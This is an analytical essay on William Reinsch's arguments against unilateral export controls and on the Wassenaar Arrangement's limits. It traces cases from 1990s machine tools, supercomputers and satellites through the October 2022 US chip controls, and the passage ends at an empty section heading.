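# William Reinsch on unilateral and allied export controls, and the limits of the Wassenaar Arrangement

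## Reinsch's case against acting alone, and the 1990s controls it came from

William Reinsch is an American trade specialist who ran US controls on exports of civilian technology with military uses as under secretary of commerce for export administration from 1994 to 2001. He was then president of the National Foreign Trade Council, a business association for multinational companies, until 2016, and over the same years sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He next joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. He wrote in a note under his CSIS column *A Summit of Equals* that he had retired from CSIS on March 29, 2026, and would keep writing. His CSIS profile page, *William Alan Reinsch*, lists columns up to November 2026.

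Reinsch has argued in testimony and columns since the 1990s that when a country acts alone to restrict a technology, it usually hurts its own firms and seldom keeps the technology from its target.

### How a dual-use licence works

A dual-use item is a good, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can shape an airliner's turbine blades or a submarine's propeller. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration in Reinsch's time, controls exports of these items and keeps a list of them, the Commerce Control List.

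In a September 1997 article for a US government journal, Reinsch explained how export licensing works. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item and the destination, and sometimes on the buyer and the intended use. If one is needed, the exporter applies to Commerce before shipping. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy, among others, recommend approval or denial, and disputes go through a series of higher committees and finally to the president. Agencies initially disagreed on perhaps 5 percent of applications, and almost none of these reached cabinet secretaries. A catch-all provision also lets Commerce require a licence for any item going to a weapons-proliferation project.

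Some entries on the list reflect multilateral controls, which many countries agree on and each applies under its own law. Others reflect unilateral controls, which one country imposes without matching restrictions by other producers. Reinsch calls an arrangement between the two a mini-regime, in which a small group of the countries that produce a given technology control it together.

US export controls also apply to goods abroad. A firm in a third country may need US approval to resell American goods or goods with American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends to some foreign goods made using US technology, so a chip made in Asia can fall under US law even if it has no American components. Several allies objected to re-export controls as an attempt to legislate for other countries, but Reinsch defended them as vital in 1997.

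### Three claims about cost and effect

His case against acting alone contains three causal claims, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

In a 2021 CSIS column, *Export Control Policy Rears Its Ugly Head Once Again*, Reinsch argued that high-tech firms pay for their next product with sales of the current one, so a ban on selling older chips to China takes money away from developing newer chips, including those the US military will want. He doubted that federal subsidies could fully make up the difference. His argument assumes that sales to China provide a large part of a firm's income and that the firm can't find other buyers. If those sales are small, or the firm already sells everything it can make, the ban may not reduce research.

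Unilateral controls can also lead to backfilling, in which foreign suppliers take the sales that controlled firms give up. Backfilling depends on foreign availability, which means that a supplier outside the controlling country's reach offers a comparable product. That supplier also needs spare capacity and a government that will let it sell. In a 2022 CSIS column, *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, Reinsch borrowed a comparison from Eric Hirschhorn, another former under secretary, who likened unilateral controls to damming half the river. The backfilling argument fails where American firms are the only source, where the other producers impose the same control, or where the foreign direct product rule also restricts the foreign rival.

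The remaining claim is that buyers and rivals develop alternatives. They may design out the American content, replacing US parts or tools with other suppliers' so that the product escapes US controls. They may design around the controlled technology by developing a different one that does not need it. The target's government may also pay for a whole domestic industry. The claim assumes that the control changes somebody's plans, and it fails if the technology is too hard to replace in the time that matters. It is also much weaker if the target had already decided to build its own, and Reinsch grants something close to this about China. In *Export Control*, an October 2022 column for CSIS, he wrote that Xi Jinping had chosen independent development and that US sanctions had accelerated it.

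These claims are less consistent than they appear in a short column. A target country that can buy from Germany has less reason to build its own machine, so thorough backfilling ought to weaken the push toward self-sufficiency, and a tight control by every producer ought to strengthen it. Lost revenue is a cost of any control that stops sales, joint or not, so only backfilling is specifically an argument against acting alone.

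Suppose a customer buys 100 machine tools a year at $1 million each, 40 from American makers and 60 from foreign makers, and every maker spends a tenth of its revenue on research.

| Invented case | Tools the buyer gets | American sales | Other makers' sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| US control, no backfilling | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| US control, full backfilling | 100 | 0 | 100 |
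| Control by all producers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The American makers lose $40 million in sales and $4 million in research funding under every version of the control. Without backfilling, the buyer is 40 tools short. With full backfilling, the buyer gets all 100 tools, and the foreign makers have an extra $4 million a year for research. Most real cases should fall in between. If the foreign makers can build only 25 extra tools, for example, the buyer gets 85.

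### Machine tools and chip plants for China

Reinsch appeared before Congress 54 times as under secretary, by the count in his 2021 CSIS column, usually to answer the charge that the administration was letting critical technology escape. One of those appearances, in April 2000, was about the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country export-control forum that succeeded the Cold War committee CoCom. His testimony, *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2000), contains his two best examples of backfilling.

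The first concerns five-axis machine tools, which can produce complicated shapes in one pass because they move a cutting head and a workpiece along three straight axes and two rotating ones at once. The United States had approved only two sales of them to China in recent years, while its Wassenaar partners had approved more than twenty. This is strong evidence that China could buy the machines elsewhere, but weaker evidence of lost American sales, because Reinsch did not say how many orders American makers had sought or could have won.

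In *Critical Technology Assessment* (2009), the BIS analysts Watts, Bolton and Miller counted 217 applications to export five-axis mills, grinders and similar machines to all destinations from 2001 to 2007. BIS approved 184 of them and denied three. Only two applicants withdrew because the wait had cost them the sale. Yet the United States was losing market share to European and Asian makers, especially South Korea's, and its licences for China took longer than those of other Wassenaar members. By then China and Taiwan could also build mills, though not grinders, about as accurate as American ones. So foreign alternatives did appear. Refusals can hardly explain much of the lost share, although the figures leave out firms that never applied.

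James Lewis, a CSIS colleague of Reinsch's and one of Wassenaar's negotiators, gives a harsher account in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. In the 1980s a Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union tools for making quieter submarines, and Lewis says the tight US controls that followed drove most American toolmakers out of business. He offers no figures for this, and the approval rate after 2001 does not suggest that controls were crippling the industry.

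Reinsch's other example was Project 909, a Chinese programme to build a modern chip plant. Its joint venture, Shanghai Hua Hong NEC, had the Japanese firm NEC as its foreign partner and would use the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Japan approved the venture before the US government had finished debating whether to let American companies apply for a licence. Japan, the Netherlands and Germany had all told Washington that they would sell chipmaking equipment to China even if the United States would not.

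The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, gave firmer examples in *Export Controls* (2002). In May 1998 Commerce refused to let Emcore, of New Jersey, sell a Chinese research institute a machine for making compound semiconductors, which can be used in missiles and satellites. The institute bought a similar machine from Aixtron of Germany, and the US government protested to Berlin. In 2001 a Chinese chipmaker grew tired of waiting for an American licence, cancelled its order with the California firm ETEC and bought from Micronic of Sweden instead. Commerce later approved the sale of a more advanced ETEC machine to the same chipmaker.

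But GAO had asked the trade association's members for such stories, received six and could verify only two. It also found that the government had reviewed nearly $1.6 billion in licences for chipmaking equipment and materials for China over four years and had denied about half a percent by value. Denials on that scale could not have deprived the industry of the money it needed for research. The denial figures may miss some of the damage, since only 64.6 percent of the equipment applications were approved, and ETEC lost its order because of delay. On this evidence, the 1990s chip-equipment controls strongly support Reinsch's argument about backfilling but only weakly support his argument about lost revenue.

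### Computers, where there was little to backfill with

The fight over high-performance computers was about whether export controls can work on a product that American firms sell by the thousand. Regulators rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and in 1993 they still treated a machine of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. In October 1995 President Clinton announced a policy that let firms sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The limit for military buyers in those countries was 2,000 MTOPS.

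In *Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, his September 1998 defence of that policy, Reinsch put controllability ahead of foreign availability. By controllability he meant whether licensing could in practice keep the machines from people determined to have them. Makers had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, and owners could raise a machine's performance by adding boards. Dealers sold used machines over the internet, and the *New York Times* had quoted an official of a close European ally as saying that the country advised its exporters to ignore US re-export controls. Reinsch thought well-funded weapons programmes would get hold of anything much below 10,000 MTOPS. He also doubted that they needed that much computing power, since American engineers had built the existing US arsenal with computers of less than 1,000 MTOPS. American computer makers earned about half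 their revenue abroad, and a threshold set too low would in effect subsidise their foreign competitors.

GAO disagreed on nearly every point. In testimony published in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), its associate director Harold Johnson said that the Stanford University study behind the 1995 decision lacked empirical support for calling the machines uncontrollable, and that the government had not assessed what China or Russia might do with them, except for nuclear weapons. Subsidiaries of American firms dominated the overseas market and had to obey American rules, so countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restriction. China acquired 77 of these machines between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences. The Department of Energy produced its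 nuclear assessment more than two years after the rules changed, and concluded that China's weapons programme stood to gain the most.

Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the full committee, thought the Stanford study was based mainly on commercial interests. Senator Thad Cochran, who had asked for GAO's review, pointed out that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American supercomputers after the 1995 change.

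GAO had the stronger argument about the market as it stood in 1998. The United States held most of that market, and backfilling by foreign suppliers was a forecast of what tighter controls would bring. Reinsch was right about where the technology was going. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress, put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so ordinary office machines had caught up with the 7,000 ceiling within a decade. Neither side measured how much Chinese weapons designers gained by having such machines several years early, and that question remains open.

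### Satellites and the disputed market share

Market-share figures for satellites make the case against acting alone look more settled than it is. In 1996 the government moved commercial satellites from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons exports, to Commerce's dual-use list. Investigators then alleged that two American companies had helped a Chinese launch firm work out why its rockets had failed. In 1998 Congress responded by putting satellites back under ITAR, effective in 1999, though hardly any other country treated commercial satellites as arms.

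The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) restates the official figures from a 2007 study. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005, and BIS estimated that the ITAR process led to an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. Foreign makers had begun to design out American parts and advertise their satellites as "ITAR-free." An earlier study, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, showed the American share falling 30 points to 45 percent in 2000 and attributed the drop mainly to the new controls.

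Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, another CSIS publication, disputes much of this. The industry books a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so many of the satellites in the 1996–1998 figure were ordered while ITAR still applied. The same lag makes a collapse in 2000 hard to attribute to a rule that took effect in 1999. The dot-com crash bankrupted American satellite operators in those years, and Europe and China had their own reasons to build space industries. By 2013, with ITAR still in force, the American share had climbed to 69 percent. The leading ITAR-free model turned out to contain American parts that suppliers had shipped without a licence, and its maker had already dropped the line.

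The recovery is hard to reconcile with Lewis's claim that American firms lost market share permanently, but it does not disprove companies' reports of lost orders. Hoffner puts those losses at about 1 percent of US space revenue and 17 percent of foreign sales, which is small for the industry as a whole but large for a firm that depends on exports. However, the companies wanted the rule changed, which may have influenced their reports, and Satellite Today's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) quoted a trade specialist who warned that new technology and swings in demand make any estimate uncertain.

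### The controls he wanted

Reinsch spent seven years administering export controls and has never argued for abolishing them. In the 1997 article, he wanted them on what he called choke-point technologies. These are technologies that are essential to building a given weapon or missile and that governments can control because of their special qualities, few producers or limited other uses. He thought computers met neither condition. Five-axis tools matter for weapons, but too many countries sold them. Having few producers makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. Chipmaking equipment had only a handful of major producers, and the American restrictions still failed because the others wanted the Chinese market.

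Reinsch left some room for acting alone. He testified in April 2000 that controls without partners are of doubtful security benefit "except in a very few cases", which he did not list.

For technologies that were not choke points, Reinsch favoured keeping adversaries one or two generations behind by having the United States sell them older technology and withhold the newest. In the October 2022 CSIS column, he wrote that this policy had let American firms invest their Chinese revenue in their next products while giving China little extra reason to develop its own. By then, though, he had begun to doubt that the policy was still enough.

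GAO learned in March 2001 of a goal to keep China two generations behind in chipmaking. Its source was the under secretary for export administration, whom it did not name. GAO did not find the goal in the regulations, and the Commerce, Defense and State Departments denied that it was policy. By GAO's measure, China's best plants were one generation behind or less in 2002, and they were still one behind when GAO looked again in 2008. A one-generation gap meets the looser version of the goal but not the stricter, two-generation version. It is also unclear how much of the remaining gap was due to the licences, because American, European and Japanese firms had all sold China equipment for making chips less than two generations behind the leading edge.

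## Why Reinsch thinks the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot carry chip controls

During the Cold War, the United States could veto allied sales of sensitive equipment to China. It did this through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in which most NATO members, Japan and Australia agreed on what to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, gives its members no say over one another's exports. Reinsch once expected it to grow stronger but has since concluded that it cannot handle controls on advanced chips. He would rather leave those controls to small groups of producing countries.

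### CoCom's veto and what replaced it

Casey (2023) recounts in *Export Controls—International Coordination* that nine governments, including the American, British and French, had set up CoCom by January 1950 without a treaty. They drew up common lists of goods, which each government wrote into its own law. Every member had to agree to any change to a list. A member that wanted to sell one of the most sensitive items to a communist country had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block the sale. The other members noticed that the United States asked for the most exceptions and also cast the most vetoes.

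The members never agreed on how much to restrict. Washington often wanted an embargo broad enough to slow the Soviet economy. European governments, whose countries depended more on trade with the East, preferred to restrict only goods with clear military uses. In a 2022 column for CSIS, Reinsch recalled many cases in which a country took an interest in controlling a technology only once it dominated the market.

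After the Soviet Union collapsed, the allies saw little reason to keep CoCom, which shut down on March 31, 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took two and a half years to negotiate. Russia and Ukraine were among the 33 founding members, and India became the 42nd member in December 2017.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at most | 33 in 1996, 42 today |
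| Target | Soviet bloc, China and other communist states | None |
| Changing the control lists | By consensus | By consensus |
| Selling a listed item | For the most sensitive items, every member had to agree | Each government decides for itself |
| Selling what another member has refused to sell | Against the rules | Allowed |

Wassenaar members agree to control the items on its lists, usually by requiring exporters to apply for a licence, but they do not agree to refuse the licence. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the most advanced chips, from the Dutch firm ASML. The machine was already on the Wassenaar list, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), but that gave Washington no right to block the sale, so American officials lobbied the Dutch government. According to the German research institute SWP,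 they succeeded in late 2019.

### One entry's route into law

In December 2024 the members agreed to control technology for making the metal alloy powders used in high-performance 3D printing. Like any new entry, it began as a proposal, which technical experts from the member states had to work through before the plenary, the meeting of all members. Only the plenary can adopt a proposal. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, the plenary normally meets once a year, in December, and Reinsch notes that members fix the agenda far in advance. If one state objects, the proposal usually has to wait another year.

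The plenary's decision did not yet bind any exporter, because Wassenaar has no legal force of its own. For firms in the European Union, the next step was an updated EU control list, which the European Commission adopted on September 8, 2025, according to Helder's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*. The list came into force on November 15, as Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls* records, more than eleven months after the plenary. National authorities then decide on each licence.

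Reinsch and his colleague Altynay Junusova estimated in *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (CSIS, November 2024) that adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years. If the EU needs another eleven months, nearly four years could pass between a proposal and a rule that European firms must obey.

### How Reinsch changed his mind

In his 1997 article, Reinsch already saw that Wassenaar lacked a strong central authority and specific targets, and that its many members would struggle to reach consensus. He was still confident that discipline would grow as Wassenaar's procedures became routine. He wrote that agreements to limit arms rarely start out complete, and that the years spent building confidence are worthwhile.

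Reinsch was more positive about Russia in April 2000, when he told the Senate that the membership of Russia, Ukraine and other former Warsaw Pact countries was one of the arrangement's major successes, because they had promised to develop effective export controls and to end destabilising arms sales to Iran. But he had already seen decision-making by consensus fail in 1999, when a few countries blocked significant progress in a review of members' basic obligations. He did not name those countries, and he pointed out that the other control regimes also worked by consensus.

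Reinsch advised the senators to give up what he called the myth of CoCom. For seven years the partners had said they would never again accept a veto over their exports, because they expected Washington to use it to enforce its own sanctions, such as those against Iran and Cuba. He doubted that Americans would want a veto either, since it would let Russia block US sales to security partners in Asia and the Middle East.

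By 2022, Reinsch thought Russia's presence made agreement on new controls "probably impossible". In his 2023 CSIS column *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, he called consensus on anything "virtually impossible". He added that meeting only once a year to make decisions was too slow to keep up with technological change.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member, explains much of the change, but Reinsch was also judging the arrangement against a different task. In 2000 the model threat was Iraq, which had built up its forces before the Gulf War with Russian and French weapons and with industrial equipment from around the world. Russia supplied such weapons, so its promises were useful. In 2022 the task was to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China. Russia does not make either at the leading edge, so its consent would barely strengthen the controls, but it could still block an item from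 being listed.

### Would removing Russia be enough?

Expelling Russia would end its vetoes. It would speed up decisions only where Russian objections had caused the delay, because the other 41 members would still meet once a year and then change their own laws. It also would not give them a common policy on China.

Reinsch's own testimony is the best evidence for this last point. In 2000, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, which all produced chipmaking equipment, would not join American limits on supplying it to China. Wassenaar partners had consistently said that China was not a target, and many wanted it to join the arrangement. Russia's departure that year would not have changed these positions.

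The arrangement's own terms are also an obstacle, because its founders agreed not to direct it against any state or group of states and not to impede genuine civilian trade. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS assistant secretary, and the researcher Emily Weinstein explained in WorldECR (2022) that most allies had built their export laws around the multilateral lists. These allies therefore had legal authority to restrict exports of unlisted goods to a particular country only for a few purposes, such as stopping weapons proliferation. A government that wanted to join a chip control against China might first have to pass a law.

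The testimony is old, and the partners' positions have changed since. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in 2023 to restrict chipmaking tools, but they did so in direct talks with Washington, not through Wassenaar, of which Russia was still a member. That same year, SWP reported that many Europeans regarded a coalition explicitly aimed at China as a provocation that would endanger trade. Some members can therefore agree on a China policy, but nothing in Wassenaar's rules would extend it to the rest.

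### What members have agreed since 2022

Reinsch's claim that consensus is virtually impossible on "anything" is too strong. In December 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia and the other members adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor. They also revised the entry on high-performance computers, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). Members updated the lists again at the 2023 plenary.

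The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) records that, besides the metal-powder entry, members agreed in 2024 to control sub-orbital spacecraft and clarified an entry on coated substrates for making semiconductors. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updates to entries on lasers, cameras and seabed-surveying equipment, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights, but no new controls. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

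These statements cover only what passed, and members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders cannot count the vetoes. But the European Commission (2025) wrote that the control regimes had made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult. The Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI reported in June 2026 that Wassenaar had failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Members had still used it to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D-printing technology, and a number of them later imposed those controls under their own laws.

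Despite the deadlock, members can still clean up the control lists and occasionally add a military technology. But they have not been able to agree on several of the newer technologies that matter most to Washington, which is enough to support Reinsch's conclusion about chip controls.

Since 2025 the United States has also been pulling back. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek 'Massive' Increase in China Penalties* (2025) describes a recording from that March in which Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told staff that the multilateral system was "less effective and less relevant" and that the bureau should spend less on it. BIS had paused approvals for staff to travel to Wassenaar meetings. Kessler said he had not formally rejected any trips but was checking whether they were worth the money.

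Kessler shares Reinsch's impatience with slow procedures but draws a very different conclusion. He put the American lead over China at 18 to 36 months and did not want to spend 12 of them in talks with Europe or Japan. He preferred to decide which controls the allies should adopt and then press them to comply. Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, replied that the country needed more cooperation with partners. The United States was still a member of Wassenaar in December 2025, but SIPRI now says it was a leading one "until recently", so Russian vetoes alone no longer explain the arrangement's difficulties.

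### Expelling Russia, or working around it

"Wassenaar minus one" is the usual name for the arrangement without Russia. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and creating one would require Russia's vote. Reinsch also expected other members to oppose expulsion, which could leave Wassenaar "minus three or four". Russia has little reason to leave voluntarily, since membership gives it standing and lets it block proposals that would hurt its interests.

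The other members can instead adopt the controls that Russia blocks. In 2024 EU governments discussed a legal framework for adopting controls that Russia had vetoed. On May 23, 2025, the member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted further controls, including in their capacity as Wassenaar members. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that during 2025 more states adopted controls that Russia had blocked. This approach preserves the technical work done in Vienna, where the arrangement is based, and doesn't require expelling anyone. But it depends on each government choosing to act, and industry groups have complained about inconsistent national rules.

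There is a good case for keeping Wassenaar, however weak its plenary has become. The EU builds its dual-use list from those of the multilateral regimes. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are outside the arrangement but apply similar controls, and The Star reports that even China has taken some entries from its lists, including ones on drones. If the members dissolved Wassenaar, many national laws would rest on lists that nobody was updating. Its broad membership also helps, because a control on an item that Russia or India can supply works better if both have accepted it.

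### A fifth regime

Wolf and Weinstein wanted to keep Wassenaar and the three regimes for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology, and to add a fifth regime for a core group of "techno-democracies". Its members could control goods, uses and buyers for reasons the existing regimes do not cover, including China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies.

Wolf and Weinstein feared that the cooperation over Russia would fade without a formal structure, and they proposed building one in stages. The allies would first record in a common document the similar controls they had just imposed on Russia. They would then write a charter and quickly agree on a new joint control, most likely on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes. Each member would have to give itself the legal power to restrict exports to named countries. In return, the United States would exempt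 members' exports from most of its rules that apply abroad.

Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, took up the idea, and Reinsch thought it was a good one but raised several doubts in his CSIS column. Governments that had acted quickly against Russia might not do so against China, which is a far bigger market and more able to retaliate. They would also have to decide what cooperation meant, which could range from meeting every three months to discuss trends to vetoing one another's exports, as in CoCom. Reinsch expected the answer to lie somewhere in between and warned Estevez to prepare for "a long slog".

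That was a fair forecast. In June 2026 SIPRI cited the lack of support for such alternatives as evidence that the existing regimes still serve a function that nothing else does.

### Mini-regimes

Reinsch prefers mini-regimes, which are small groups of producers. He argued in *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* that these would be easier to create and run. The members would not have to settle a general policy on China, and a country with nothing to sell would have no vote. His example was chipmaking tools, for which Washington needed agreements with only a handful of producers, all of them friendly.

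A mini-regime deals well with Russian blocking and should shorten negotiations. It does less to resolve the disagreement over China, since three of the four members of a mini-regime for chipmaking tools in 2000 would have wanted to sell to China. With so few producers, a single holdout can also undo the control by supplying what the others withhold.

Reinsch acknowledged that extending Washington's controls to other technologies would involve more producers. A coalition's membership could also become outdated when a new country learns to make the product. SWP warns that a small coalition could become a Maginot Line, giving an illusion of security while outsiders supply the goods. Mini-regimes therefore suit technologies that are hard to copy and whose makers already agree about the buyer. In 2023, chipmaking tools fit that description better than most technologies.

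### National controls with a reward for matching them

In September 2024 BIS tried a looser approach, introducing controls on quantum computing, chipmaking equipment and other technologies together with a licence exception for countries that had equivalent controls. An American firm can ship a covered item to such a country without applying for an individual licence. Junusova and Reinsch counted eleven eligible countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for every one.

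The exception works much like the bargain that Wolf and Weinstein had proposed, but without the new institution. A government that adopts the control gets easier access to American technology, and it can act without waiting for a plenary or for Russia's consent. Several governments had begun adopting controls before the exception existed. France imposed national controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February 2024, Britain updated its list in March, and Canada followed in June.

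Junusova and Reinsch saw two main risks. Governments may leave out an important supplier if they misjudge which companies matter in each technology. The United States may also go back to applying its own rules abroad if its partners do not adopt equivalent controls.

Another limit is that two countries with identical control lists can still make different decisions about sales to China. A government may require a licence to export a quantum computer, qualify for the 2024 American exception and then approve a sale to a Chinese buyer that Washington would have refused. CoCom's members could have vetoed such a sale. Under the exception, Washington can only try to persuade the other government or threaten to take away its easier access to American technology.

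## The October 2022 chip controls as a test of the argument

On October 7, 2022, before any other producing country had agreed to join, BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Reinsch had warned against acting alone since the 1990s. American firms had almost no foreign rivals for some of the restricted goods and several for others, so the rule tests his argument under both conditions.

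### What the rule restricted

According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the rule blocked sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as the A100, which the American chip designer Nvidia had released in 2020. The controls also applied to factories abroad, so TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, could not make equally powerful ones for Chinese customers.

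American toolmakers needed a licence to equip Chinese plants that made advanced processors or memory. This covered processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and more advanced ones, according to Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS report on chipmaking equipment. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to work in support of such plants, which affected the engineers who install and repair the machines.

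The ceiling had previously risen with each new generation of chips, but the October 2022 ceiling was meant to stay fixed. In *The Dust Begins to Settle*, a CSIS column from late 2022, Reinsch wrote that the rule covered less than 1 percent of chips being sold but would cover more as technology advanced. Its coverage of AI chips has since grown. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Nvidia's output in 2026 consists mainly of its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin processors, which are far more powerful than the A100. Epoch AI counts the H100, which began shipping in 2022, as two generations old, so a policy of keeping China two generations behind would probably allow its export to China by now.

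BIS also tightened the rule a year later to restrict two slightly weaker chips, the A800 and H800, that Nvidia had designed for China in response. CSIS (2025) reported that BIS thought such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

| Update | Main additions |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The A800 and H800; more chipmaking tools, including some older lithography machines; 43 more countries, to stop resale to China |
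| September 2024 | Technology for the next generation of transistors, and more chipmaking tools |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor; 24 types of chipmaking tool; 140 more firms on the Entity List, which names foreign buyers that exporters need a licence to supply |

### Reinsch's four questions

Reinsch had "mixed feelings" about the rule. It ended a 30-year policy that he had helped create but already doubted. He thought China had already chosen self-reliance and that the rule reinforced that choice. He called the rule a "gamble" because he expected it to work in the short run but feared it would leave the United States weaker in the long run.

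Reinsch asked how the rule would affect American firms' revenue, and so their investment in new products. He also asked whether China would speed up its own development, and whether other countries would design American technology out of their products or try to compete in the industry themselves.

He expected a revenue loss of $4–6 billion, mostly in manufacturing equipment, though he did not say over what period. He was certain that China would speed up. The last two questions were harder to answer, because other countries had good reasons to try, but the industry's costs and technical demands would keep most newcomers out for some time.

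All four questions are about costs. Reinsch largely took the benefit for granted, writing that the rule would probably deny China the AI capabilities that worried U.S. officials. Whether the rule achieved this is just as important to his case, because a costly control can still work.

### Japan and the Netherlands join in part

When Reinsch wrote his column, nearly two months after the rule, no ally had agreed to match it. He expected the allies to cooperate tacitly and avoid an overt agreement. In late January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands reached a deal with Washington, although some officials preferred to call it an "understanding", according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. Both countries adopted their own controls that year. Without those controls, ASML, Tokyo Electron and other toolmakers could have taken over much of the business that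 American firms had to give up.

The new Japanese and Dutch controls were still looser than the American ones. Reinsch and colleagues found that both countries had weaker rules on what a buyer could do with a tool and no close equivalent of the Entity List. Japanese and Dutch engineers could also stay on site in Chinese plants. Toolmakers usually station service teams with their customers, so this gave Japanese and Dutch firms service income and a selling point. South Korea, Israel and Germany, which also make chip tools, had adopted no similar controls by late 2024. Talks on a fuller agreement with Japan and the Netherlands had reportedly broken down over tools for memory and older processors.

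Washington could have tried to close these gaps with the foreign direct product rule. But allied governments said they would not help enforce a wider version of it, and American officials planned to exempt Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. In 2025 the second Trump administration went back to negotiating and asked the Japanese and Dutch governments to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from maintaining machines in China, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons.

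### Lost sales in a growing market

Two years after the October 2022 rule, Reinsch judged in CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* that it had cost chipmakers little and makers of chipmaking equipment more. Soon after the rule, Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, cut its sales forecast for one quarter by about $400 million, according to CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*.

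*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 New York Fed study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, estimates the damage to American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain, and their revenue fell 8.6 percent. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls. Foreign firms selling to the controlled customers saw their revenue and profits rise, which is consistent with backfilling.

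These results do not isolate the effect of the October 2022 rule. A chart in Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* shows that the data go back to at least 2016, and the study tracks what happens when the US government lists particular Chinese firms. The 2022 rule also restricted exports of whole classes of goods to all of China.

Toolmakers' own accounts seem to show the opposite. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compared the China revenue of the six largest toolmakers. At the three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, sales to China grew faster than sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. The Dutch and Japanese firms also did better in China than elsewhere. In the first quarter of 2024, Chinese buyers accounted for 45 percent of the major Western toolmakers' revenue, nearly double their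 share a year earlier.

Much of this was stockpiling by Chinese chipmakers, who expected tighter rules. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive warned that they would probably soon buy less. The CSIS figures end in 2024, so they can't show how American sales changed once the stockpiling slowed.

Rising sales can also hide a loss. Suppose Chinese plants spend $20 billion a year on tools and buy half of them from American firms. If spending doubles and the American share falls to 35 percent, American sales rise from $10 billion to $14 billion, but they would have reached $20 billion at the old share. American toolmakers told Reinsch and his colleagues that something like this was happening. They had an interest in saying so, and Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, another American toolmaker, funded the equipment report. Reinsch and his colleagues said there was too little public data to measure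 the loss and proposed that the Commerce Department survey the industry.

Reinsch was right about which firms would lose sales, but his $4–6 billion figure remains unconfirmed. His claim that lost sales mean less research is weakest for Nvidia, which roughly doubled its output of AI chips in 2025 and, by McGuire's account, could barely keep up with American demand.

### Did the rule speed up China's toolmakers?

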